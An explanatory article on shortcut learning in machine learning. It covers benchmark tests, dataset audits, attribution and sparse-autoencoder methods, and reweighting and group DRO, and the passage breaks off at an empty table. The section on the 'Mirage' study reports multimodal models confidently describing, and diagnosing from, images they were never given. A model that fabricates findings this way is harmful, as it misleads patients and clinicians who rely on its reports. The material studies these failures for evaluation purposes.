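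For some prediction tasks, the networks reached just over 80% accuracy, while a very simple alternative, using tumour grade alone, reached around 75%. Pathologists already record the grade, so the networks added about five percentage points in those tasks.

A fall in a model's score within strata does not by itself measure how much the model relied on a shortcut. High-grade tumours resemble each other more than tumours in general do, so even an ideal model might find them harder to tell apart, and scores from smaller groups are less certain. Comparing the network with grade avoids this problem. The comparison shows how little the network's predictions added beyond grade, though not where those predictions came from.

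*Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* reviewed 110 studies and found support for the idea that slides contain molecular information. The two findings are compatible, because tissue features linked to grade or MSI carry information about other biomarkers. But the difference between detecting a biomarker and detecting features associated with it matters for a patient whose tumour has MSI and no BRAF mutation. The Warwick researchers accept that the models could help with screening and triage but not that they can replace molecular tests.

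### Questions about images the models never received

A missing-input test removes the input the model is meant to use. If a model answers questions about X-rays nearly as well without the X-rays, the questions must contain other clues. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this on large models that accept both text and images.

The researchers first gave models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 200 questions about images, in 20 categories, without the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. The researchers call such a description a mirage. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas number plate and diagnosed an acute stroke from an MRI scan that did not exist. When the researchers added an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most of the models produced mirages 90–100% of the time.

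The team then ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images, and calculated a mirage score:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%.$$

On average the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and medical benchmarks tended to be at the upper end.

Guessing can raise these scores. A model with 75% accuracy on a yes/no benchmark would have a mirage score of 67% even if it guessed at random whenever the image was missing. The table below gives figures for MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images. The last column subtracts 20 points from both accuracies, because guessing would give 20% accuracy if every question has five options.

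| Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Score after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

The two older models' results are still striking, but Gemini-3-Pro's are much less so. Gemini-3-Pro's results also contradict the paper's claim that every model got more of its accuracy without images than it gained from them, because it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

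The most extreme result concerns ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only language model on 100,000 of its training questions with the images removed. On held-out questions, this model beat all the large multimodal models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had trained on questions from the same source, and nothing in the comparison suggests that the radiologists had practised on them. The result is therefore better evidence about the questions than about the skill of the model or the radiologists. It shows that a model can score well on a held-out test by using a pattern in how the questions were written.

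GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was removed without comment. Benchmark designers often use the first kind of prompt to find questions that can be answered without the image, so they may miss some. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in a different mode when it behaves as if an image were present, though they did not examine its internal workings.

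Asadi and colleagues also propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On MicroVQA this left 240 questions, and accuracy with images fell to between 15% and 23%. The cleaning itself can lower scores, so these results don't show that the models can barely interpret microscope images. It keeps only questions on which the models' text-based guesses are wrong, so a model that falls back on such a guess will score below chance. It also removes questions that models answer correctly by luck. Three models guessing at random would remove 49% of five-option questions. Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

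The paper had not been peer reviewed when Live Science reported on it in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate*. Other work supports the general finding but shows that benchmarks vary widely in how much scores depend on the images. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-5's score on *New England Journal of Medicine* cases fell from 80.89 to 67.56 without the images, while scores on *JAMA* cases stayed relatively stable across models. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of online consultations chosen because the patients' photographs mattered to the doctor's reply, images raised the leading models' scores by 14 to 20 points, in some cases nearly doubling them.

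Removing different parts of a question helps to locate the clue a model is using. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) tests each question in full, without the image, without the question text, and with only the answer options. If a model can answer from the options alone, the wrong ones are probably too implausible.

When a test set has an uneven mix of answers, a model can score well by favoring the most common one. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) included a text-only model as a control. It answered "yes" to 92.6% of questions about whether a finding was present. In one block of questions, every finding was present, and the control scored 91.8%, 4.5 points more than a model that was given the X-rays.

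If a model's accuracy falls to chance without the image, it could not find the answer in the text. It may still be using a shortcut within the image, such as a marker from a particular hospital. High accuracy without the image shows that the benchmark cannot demonstrate visual skill, though the model may well use the image when given one.

### Shuffled labels, backgrounds and swapped images

A permutation test checks whether a score could have come from chance. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the entire procedure, including any choice of settings, and does this many times. If $b$ of $m$ shuffled runs score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

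$$\frac{b+1}{m+1},$$

so 99 shuffles with no equally good score give 0.01. A low p-value is evidence that the inputs really are related to the labels in these data. It doesn't rule out a confounder, because shuffling breaks the marker's link to the label along with every other link.

A more informative version of the permutation test shuffles labels only within each hospital or tumour grade. Each hospital then keeps its proportion of sick patients, so a model that identifies only the hospital will do as well on shuffled labels as on real ones. Doing better on the real labels shows that the model found something beyond the factor held fixed.

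Shuffling the labels can also expose leakage caused by having the same patients in the training and test sets. If the researcher shuffles the labels patient by patient, all of a patient's images still have the same label. A network that scores well above chance on the shuffled test labels must have recognised patients from the training set.

Training on only the background is a missing-input test for images. For the titanium alloy, one could mask the Bragg reflections and train a new network on what remains. If the new network still estimated the phases accurately, the background would contain a usable shortcut, although the original network might not have used it. If it failed, this would show only that this network learned nothing useful from the background with this many examples. The mask has to be the same in every image, because its shape could otherwise reveal where the reflections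 were.

Researchers can also edit test cases into counterexamples, for instance by adding a hospital's marker to X-rays of healthy patients. The chest-radiography study instead keeps each question, replaces the X-ray with one for which the opposite answer is correct, and counts how often the model's answer flips. A text-only model cannot pass this test because its input stays the same.

A model that passes the marker test does not rely on that marker, but it may rely on another cue. If the model's answer flips when one X-ray is swapped for another, that is weaker evidence, because the new X-ray may differ in its marker as well as in the disease. A failed test can also mislead, because editing may leave traces that make the image unlike any the model has seen.

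### Data from another hospital

External validation tests a finished model on data that other people collected elsewhere. Unlike the edited images, these data can expose shortcuts that nobody suspected. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* describes classifiers that predicted mutations less well on another hospital's slides than on data from their original collection. It also describes a set of models that had been tested at only one centre.

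Such a fall in accuracy may come from the labels rather than the images. One hospital may determine MSI by testing DNA and another by staining for repair proteins, and the two methods sometimes give different results for the same tumour. A model can then lose accuracy even if it used no shortcut.

Success at another hospital is good evidence that the model works there, but the same confounder may be present. In the Warwick example, BRAF mutations and MSI would probably occur together at many hospitals, so a model that confused them could still perform well. Testing within strata at the new hospital would make that less likely.

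The number of hospitals tested also limits what one can conclude. A model that would fail at one hospital in five has a 51% chance of passing at all three hospitals chosen at random. At 95% confidence, a model that passes at all three could still fail at up to 63% of hospitals, and one that passes at all ten could fail at up to 26%. These figures are probably optimistic, because hospitals that share data for research are hardly a random sample.

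## Finding the pattern in the data and in the model

Adding a hospital's marker to X-rays of healthy patients is a good way to test whether a model relies on the marker, but only if researchers already suspect that it does. They can look for possible unintended patterns in the dataset before training, or inside a trained model.

### Auditing what the dataset records

Medical images usually come with recorded attributes, such as the patient's age or the year of the examination. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, which checks whether a model could use any of these attributes as a shortcut. It scores each attribute for utility and detectability, the two properties a shortcut needs, and ranks the results. The paper appeared first as a preprint and then in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026.

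Utility is the mutual information between the attribute $A$ and the label $Y$, meaning how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A).$$

Suppose a set of skin photographs has 100 malignant and 100 benign lesions, with a ruler in 60 of the malignant images and 10 of the benign ones. Without any other information, the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Of the 70 images with a ruler, 60 are malignant, which leaves 0.59 bits. Of the 130 without one, 40 are malignant, which leaves 0.89 bits. The utility of the ruler is therefore

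$$1 - \left(\tfrac{70}{200} \times 0.59 + \tfrac{130}{200} \times 0.89\right) \approx 0.21 \text{ bits}.$$

In a small dataset, an attribute with many possible values can score this high by chance. If 50 photographers had each taken four of the 200 images, with no link between photographer and disease, the formula would still give about 0.22 bits on average. G-AUDIT corrects for this and rescales the result, so its published scores are not in bits.

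To measure detectability, G-AUDIT trains a network to predict the attribute from the image. It uses cross-validation, so that every prediction is for an image the network did not train on, and then calculates the mutual information between the predictions and the true values. The disease itself can inflate this score. In the skin example, a network that could detect cancer but not rulers might predict "ruler" for every malignant image and "no ruler" for every benign one, and be right 75% of the time. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate networks on the malignant and the benign images.

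Separating the data by label is a mistake when the input causes the label, for example when a patient's injuries or diseases lead to death. Among patients who died, those without serious injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if injury and disease are unrelated among patients overall. In such cases, G-AUDIT trains one network on all the data.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions.

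| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions, but a network could recover their original height. Height, width and year probably indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of a dataset that combined images from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The two clinics used different imaging systems, and the cancer clinic's images often included rulers because its staff were tracking the growth of tumours.

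The utility scores look small, so Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much harm such attributes could do. They inserted an artificial mark that any network could detect, varied how well it predicted the label, and tested the trained networks on images in which the mark pointed to the wrong label. When the mark's utility matched that of the riskiest ISIC attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because a real attribute is harder to detect and its link to the label seldom reverses completely.

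The method also works on text and tables. In medical notes labelled for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty was a greater risk than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. In intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a missing temperature that appeared as a negative number. Staff can leave out different measurements depending on the hospital's routine or how ill the patient seems, so a gap in the record may predict the outcome.

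Genuine symptoms, like shortcuts, score high on both utility and detectability, so someone who knows the subject has to judge each result. With only 250 images, low detectability may mean that the network had too few examples to learn the attribute. G-AUDIT can also only test attributes that somebody recorded. The ISIC audit did not include rulers as an attribute, so it would have missed them unless they happened to correlate with the year or image size. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier version of the method on artefacts they had inserted themselves, so those were recorded too.

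### Giving a model part of the text

Text datasets often have few recorded attributes, but researchers can still look for shortcuts with a partial-input baseline, a model trained on only part of each example. If that part should not be enough to answer the question and the model still does well, the part contains clues to the answer. This method resembles removing the images from a benchmark, except that researchers train a new model to find whatever clues remain.

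A well-known case involves SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, so the second sentence alone should not reveal the answer. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on only the second sentences, and it was right about 67% of the time, roughly twice as often as guessing. On MultiNLI, a more varied collection, it was right about 53% of the time.

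The clues came from how people made the dataset. Crowd workers saw the first sentence and wrote a second one to fit a given label. For a contradiction, they often used words such as "nobody" or "never". For a sentence that followed logically from the first, they tended to make the original vaguer, for example by replacing a place with "outdoors".

Listing the words that go with each label is unreliable for small datasets. If a word unrelated to the labels appears in three examples, and there are three equally common labels, the chance that all three examples have the same label is one in nine. A dataset with 1,000 such words would contain about 111 that look like perfect clues. Testing the classifier on held-out examples shows whether the clues recur.

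A dataset can contain unintended patterns even when a partial-input baseline fails on it, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber pointed out in 2019. Suppose each sentence of a pair contains either the word "red" or the word "blue", and the second sentence follows from the first exactly when the words match. If all four combinations are equally common, a model that sees one sentence can only guess, while a model that sees both can get every answer right by comparing the two words. Feng and colleagues also found such patterns in SNLI. By adding trivial patterns from the first sentence to a model that saw only the second, they solved 15% of the examples that earlier work had classed as hard.

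Finding a clue in the data does not show that a model given the full input relies on it. Srikanth and Rudinger reported in 2022 that models trained on complete sentence pairs used the first sentence even for examples they could have solved without it.

### Which examples a model learns first

If a shortcut is easy to learn, a network will usually fit the examples that agree with it before it fits the counterexamples. Researchers can therefore use the order of learning to find counterexamples without knowing what the shortcut is. In 2020 Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced dataset cartography, which records the probability that a model gives to each example's correct label after every pass through the data. For example $i$ and $E$ passes, the average is

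$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i \mid x_i).$$

For an X-ray whose marker agrees with its label, the network might give that label probabilities of 0.80, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99 over four training passes, an average of 0.93. For a counterexample, the probabilities might be 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.90, an average of 0.34. The network classifies both correctly after the fourth pass, so its final training accuracy does not show the difference.

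A simpler version is to stop training early and list the examples the model gets wrong. Suppose the marker agrees with the label in 930 of 1,000 images. The other 70 consist of 50 real counterexamples and 20 images with the wrong label. A network that has learned only the marker will misclassify those 70, and a radiologist can look through them for something they have in common instead of checking all 1,000.

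The 20 wrong labels show the method's main weakness. Networks learn mislabelled examples late too, and Swayamdipta and colleagues found that the examples hardest to learn often had labelling errors. Unusual but valid examples can also be hard to learn. If the network learns the intended cue first and a subtle shortcut later, the early mistakes are unrelated to the shortcut. And if the shortcut agrees with every label, there are no counterexamples to find.

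### How attribution maps are computed

In a linear model, attribution is simple to calculate because each feature contributes its value multiplied by its weight. This calculation gave the shortcut a 25/26 share in the earlier two-feature example.

A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but it does have a gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Gradients can mislead when the output has levelled off. Take a model whose output is $x$ up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger values. At $x = 5$, a small change has no effect and the gradient is zero, even though $x$ is the only thing that produced the output. Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the real input:

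$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first fifth of the path from 0 to 5 and 0 for the rest. The average gradient is 0.2, so the attribution is $5 \times 0.2 = 1$, which is the whole output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, so the result depends on which baseline the researcher picks.

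Other methods divide up the output differently. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network, giving each unit a share according to how much it contributed to the next layer. Grad-CAM weights each of a convolutional network's coarse internal maps by the output's average gradient with respect to that map, then adds the weighted maps together. Occlusion methods cover parts of the input and record how the output changes, so they need no access to the network's interior.

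A heatmap shows where in an image the network found its evidence, but not which feature it used there. A bright spot on a lung could mean that the network recognised disease or that it responded to the texture a particular scanner gives to lung images. If the network relies on a faint trace that the camera leaves across every pixel, the heatmap may show no bright spot.

### Sorting hundreds of maps

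Looking at maps one at a time is slow and can miss a shortcut that few images contain. If 3% of the images have a telltale mark, a random sample of 50 has a 22% chance of including none of them.

In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which makes an attribution map for every image, shrinks the maps and groups similar ones. A person then looks at a few examples from each group. The researchers used it on a classifier trained to recognise horses and other objects in a standard set of photographs. One group of maps for horses highlighted a corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a line of text naming their source. When the researchers removed the text, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture a horse.

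SpRAy finds recurring strategies but does not indicate which ones are shortcuts. A newer method for images, from Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, tries to separate the two by comparing maps from three networks: the one under examination, a reference network trained on balanced data, and a network trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. For each image, the researchers divide the three maps into the same grid and rank the squares by importance. They then calculate how far the examined network agrees with the attribute network once they have allowed for what both share with the reference network. If $\rho_{ta}$, $\rho_{tr}$ and $\rho_{ar}$ are the correlations between the examined ($t$), attribute ($a$) and reference ($r$) maps, this partial correlation is

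$$\frac{\rho_{ta} - \rho_{tr}\,\rho_{ar}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{tr}^2)(1-\rho_{ar}^2)}}.$$

With $\rho_{tr} = 0.6$ and $\rho_{ar} = 0.5$, a correlation of 0.3 between the examined and attribute maps gives a result of zero, because the reference network accounts for all of that correlation. A correlation of 0.7 gives 0.58, which suggests that the examined network is using areas that reveal the attribute.

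In five datasets, including Waterbirds, chest X-rays and skin lesions, Achara and colleagues calculated how much each square adds to this score and grouped images with similar patterns. A dataset could contain several patterns with different error rates, which a single average map would have blurred together. The groups also helped locate images the network was likely to get wrong. When the researchers dampened the shortcut areas inside the network and strengthened the others, performance gaps between groups of people or images generally shrank.

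However, the attribute network needs labels for the attribute, so somebody must have suspected and recorded it. The reference network also needs data balanced for that attribute, which may be hard to get from a small collection.

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a method for sound that doesn't need such a list. It divides a recording into pieces of a tenth of a second, silences different combinations of them and records how the classifier's answer changes. A second model uses these trials to estimate which moments matter most. Six audio-language models then describe what can be heard in the most important 10% of the recording. A text model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips into five recurring concepts for each class, and a concept counts only if at least three of the six audio models produced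 it.

To test this, they built small training sets of 400 clips per class in which one sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. Four of the five classifiers learned the accompanying sound as a shortcut. The one trained on liquid sounds with women's speech had a recall of 0.85 on clips with such speech but only 0.58 on clips without speech. The method correctly identified three of the four shortcuts, as "Laughter", "Male Speech" and "Speaking". For birds accompanied by wind it produced only "Continuous Sound", and a person would have had to listen to the clips to work out what that meant. It reported no shortcut for the fifth classifier, which had not learned to use the ticking clock in its clips of dogs.

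For a classifier trained on applause without laughter, the method returned some strange concepts. One was "Explosion", apparently because the audio models misclassified dense clapping. Another was "Beep", which Bolaños and colleagues trace to background music that the procedure had cut into tiny pieces. They regard this as a sign that the method can reveal unexpected shortcuts. But the beep existed only after the cutting, so someone would need to test the classifier on applause with and without music before concluding that it relies on the music.

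### Neurons that respond to the shortcut

Instead of asking which part of an image affects the final answer, researchers can ask which part affects one neuron, meaning a single unit of the network. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, turned this into a score. For neuron $i$ and image $j$, they make a Grad-CAM map and keep only its strongest area, $b_{ij}$. They compare this with a mask $m_j$ that marks the shortcut, and average the overlap over $N$ images:

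$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{|b_{ij} \cap m_j|}{|b_{ij}|}.$$

If a neuron's strongest area covers 200 pixels and 150 of them lie on the shortcut, its score for that image is 0.75.

The researchers tried this on skin images in which a coloured calibration patch appears beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. When they tested ResNet-18 on images of malignant lesions with patches added, it classified only 37% of them as malignant. Neurons in its last layer before the classifier had scores ranging from 0 to 0.8. Those with low scores responded mostly to the lesion and those with high scores to the patch, but many in between responded to the lesion in some images and the patch in others.

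A high score shows that a neuron responds to the patch, but the classifier might ignore that neuron. Switching the neuron off tests this directly. When Le and colleagues set the connections from all neurons scoring above 0.7 to zero, accuracy on malignant lesions with patches rose from 37% to 40%. After they retrained the final layer on balanced data, switching the neurons off raised accuracy from 51% to 56%. These gains show that the neurons carried part of the shortcut, but they were small, and neurons with mixed responses probably carried much of the rest. In vision transformers, the researchers had more trouble finding neurons that responded only to the shortcut.

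### Sparse autoencoders

Mixed neurons can arise because a network stores features as directions that involve many neurons. Suppose a patch raises the activations of two neurons by 1 each, while a lesion raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Each neuron responds to both the patch and the lesion, so neither neuron represents only the patch, but the direction $(1, 1)$ does.

A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions. It is a small network trained to turn another network's activations $h$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and then to rebuild the activations from that list:

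$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1), \qquad \hat h = W_2 z + b_2.$$

Training minimises the error of the copy plus a penalty on the size of the list:

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|.$$

The penalty limits each input to a few entries, which encourages every entry to represent something that recurs. People can work out what an entry represents from the inputs for which it is largest. The training doesn't use the labels for the original task, so in principle an entry can reveal a shortcut that no one thought of.

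Marks and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They then examined the sparse features that affected its answers and switched off those that seemed to concern gender. Accuracy on balanced data rose from about 62% to over 88%, while switching off random features had no effect. But the researchers knew which shortcut they had planted, and someone who didn't might have kept some of the gender-related features.

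Sparse autoencoders may not be necessary for detecting spurious correlations. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods. An autoencoder also needs many activations to train on, so with a small dataset it is more practical to use one trained on general data, though it may have no feature for an unusual scanner fault. Researchers remain interested in the approach, partly because it leaves the original model unchanged. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for fields such as medical diagnosis, where retraining a model or labelling more data is often impractical.

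Switching off a candidate feature tests whether the model depends on it, whatever method found the feature. If the feature carries the shortcut, the model's answers should change on counterexamples and stay mostly the same when the shortcut is absent. Switching off random features of similar strength shows whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Replacing the feature with its average value is often safer than setting it to zero, because zeroing it can put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. A lack of effect is harder to interpret, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere or switch to another shortcut, as the knee X-ray network did.

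Showing that the shortcut can be read from a layer is not enough. *ICON Decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods that test one concept at a time also flag concepts that are merely correlated with the outcome or with each other. If older patients mostly go to one hospital, a layer that encodes age will seem to encode the hospital too. The paper's method instead analyses many concepts together.

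### Shortcuts across the layers

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found that networks don't keep shortcuts in one particular layer where researchers could look for them. They divided four kinds of image network into six blocks, from the first layer to the last, and trained each network on clean data and on data with a shortcut. They also trained hybrids, in which some blocks learned from the clean data and the rest from the data with the shortcut. They then compared errors on clean test images to measure how much damage each part does.

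In one experiment, the shortcut was a clearly visible handwritten digit in the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs, which matched the class in nearly all the training images. ResNet-18 had an error rate of 4.3% after training on clean data and 25.3% after training on the data with digits. According to the results for the hybrids, giving the second network a final layer trained on clean data would cut its error rate to about 9%, with all the earlier blocks unchanged. A final layer trained on the data with digits would barely raise the error rate if the earlier blocks were trained on clean data.

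The damage therefore came from both the earlier blocks, which made the shortcut easy to use, and the final layer, which then relied on it and made little use of the intended cue. Tsoy and Konstantinov call these processes encoding and forgetting. When the shortcut was strongly linked to the label, the final layer accounted for 67–88% of the forgetting in every network and dataset they tested. The term "forgetting" is slightly misleading, because the earlier blocks still contained much of the information about the intended cue, and a better final layer could have used it.

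Where encoding happened depended on the shortcut and the type of network. A small vision transformer encoded about 80% of the digit shortcut in the two blocks after the first layer. In the celebrity photographs, where the shortcut was gender, about 60% of the encoding happened in the fifth of the six blocks. This seems reasonable, since recognising a person's gender takes more processing than recognising a digit in a fixed position. No single block accounted for the whole effect in any experiment.

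A search of only the last layer, like the one that used neuron scores, can therefore find the shortcut after the network has already mixed it with other information. But no single earlier layer is better for every network.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

The main objection to all this is that people tend to find only the shortcuts they are looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using networks in which they had planted shortcuts. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays and recognised dog breeds. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, each added to the training images of one class.

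To make sure that a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to images that the network did not assign to that class and measured how often its answer changed to that class. They compared networks for which this happened more than 85% of the time with normal networks, for which it happened less than 10% of the time.

The researchers examined four kinds of attribution map and two other kinds of explanation. One of those two ranks the training examples that most influenced an answer. The other, concept activation, measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, such as pictures of stripes. They tested whether each method would detect a known shortcut, whether it would make a faulty network look different from a normal one on images without the shortcut, and whether it would raise a false alarm about a normal network.

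Researchers could use attribution maps and concept activation to detect the tag and the stripes when they knew what to look for, but these methods worked less well for the blur. On ordinary images, none of the methods could reliably distinguish a faulty network from a normal one. Attribution maps also highlighted the tag or another planted signal in networks that did not depend on it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge whether dog-breed classifiers were ready for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw attribution maps, concept scores, influential training examples or only the model's answers, and a randomly chosen group was warned about possible shortcuts. None of the explanations helped unwarned participants detect the faulty models. Among those who were warned, only concept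 scores helped, and only when the shortcut was visible.

This is strong evidence against relying on a few maps to catch an unknown problem. The test on ordinary images is severe, though, because a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the image. Someone auditing a real dataset would also look at training images, some of which contain the shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) questioned the original measures and found that explanations often contain considerable information about unknown shortcuts, but in a form that people usually can't see. That suggests letting a computer compare the maps, as SpRAy and its successors do.

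The sound method comes closest to answering the criticism. Without a list of possible shortcuts, it recognisably named three out of four. But the shortcuts were common sounds that audio models have words for, and there were only five test cases. Bolaños and colleagues also did not test whether people who read the concepts would have rejected the faulty classifiers, which is what the 200 participants had to decide. The image method from Achara and colleagues needs a suspected attribute, the neuron scores need a mask of the shortcut, and G-AUDIT needs a record, so these methods are mainly useful for quickly checking a list of suspected shortcuts.

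Using several methods together reduces false alarms but does not make weak shortcuts easier to find. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for medical imaging, compared 12 detectors on artificial data with 1,000 examples. When there was no shortcut, three of the detectors still flagged one. Requiring at least seven detectors to flag a shortcut removed the false alarms, but only five flagged a weak shortcut, so the rule would have missed it.

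Knowing exactly what the intended cue looks like can partly make up for not knowing the shortcut. In the titanium study, physics determined where the Bragg reflections had to be, so a network that relied on anything else was suspect, whatever the background contained. A radiologist has a less precise expectation, because disease can appear in many parts of a lung. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that it is hard to decide which features are spurious without knowledge of the field. For traits such as race in X-rays, where even specialists don't know what the network is responding to, there is no expected location to compare the map with.

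## Changing the data or the training so that the shortcut is not used

### What the examples cannot decide

Suppose a team wants to train a model to detect lung disease, but every X-ray of a sick patient shows both diseased tissue and a metal marker, and no X-ray of a healthy patient shows either. Another team could use the same images and labels to train a model that recognises markers, and for that team the diseased tissue would be the shortcut. A training procedure that uses only these images and labels works the same way for both teams, so it cannot give each team the rule it wants, however many images there are. Its inductive bias may suit one team, but not both.

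A few counterexamples don't completely remove the difficulty. If the lung tissue predicts 80% of the labels and the marker 90%, the data show that the marker is the better predictor at these hospitals, but not which feature will still predict the labels elsewhere. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, cites Lin and colleagues for the general point that two causal accounts of how a dataset arose can imply exactly the same training data but differ on which feature is stable.

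To stop a model from using a shortcut, somebody has to add information from outside the original examples. This can be a record of which images contain the shortcut, a guess about which examples contradict it, data from several places, edited examples, or a judgement that a concept the model has learned is unwanted. The methods differ mainly in which of these they need, which also determines how much work they take and when they fail.

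### Giving the rare groups more weight

Suppose researchers have recorded which of 1,000 X-rays contain the marker. It appears in the X-rays of 475 sick patients and 25 healthy ones, and is absent from those of 25 sick patients and 475 healthy ones. The simplest correction is to give each of these four groups the same total weight in training, so that an image from a small group counts 19 times as much as one from a large group. In the weighted data, the marker no longer predicts the label.

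This costs a good deal of data. If example $i$ has weight $w_i$, the effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{16}{\frac{1}{475}+\frac{1}{25}+\frac{1}{475}+\frac{1}{25}} = 190.$$

Collecting another 950 typical images would raise the effective size only to about 195, while adding 50 more counterexamples, 25 of each kind, would raise it to about 362. A dataset of 250 images with six counterexamples of each kind has an effective size of about 46.

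Alternatively, the researchers could keep 25 images from each group and discard the other 900. This can work better than reweighting for large networks, which often memorise the reweighted exceptions. In the 2020 experiments on model size, Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models did worse on the worst group with reweighting but better with subsampling. On CelebA, a large model trained on a balanced subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small reweighted model. A model that uses the shortcut on a balanced subset has to memorise half the examples, so the shortcut no longer reduces the amount of memorisation needed.

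Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that subsampling and reweighting matched more complex methods. They also report that group labels matter more for choosing among trained models than for training them. A laboratory that can label only some of its images should therefore probably start with the validation set, the held-out examples it uses to choose settings.

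### Minimising the largest group loss

Equal weights assume that the smallest groups are the hardest, which isn't always true. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $n_g$ for the size of group $g$ and $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a stable way to do this with neural networks. The procedure keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, raises it according to that group's average loss $\ell_g$, and then updates the model:

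$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell_g}}{\sum_{k} q_k\, e^{\eta_q \ell_k}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla \ell_g(\theta).$$

For example, suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. If the step size $\eta_q$ is 0.1 and the losses stay the same for ten steps, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73. In practice, each step uses only a few examples, and the losses change as the model learns.

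The table gives worst-group accuracy for the two weighting schemes and ordinary training. MultiNLI is the collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" tend to appear in contradictions.

| Dataset | Smallest group | Ordinary training | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
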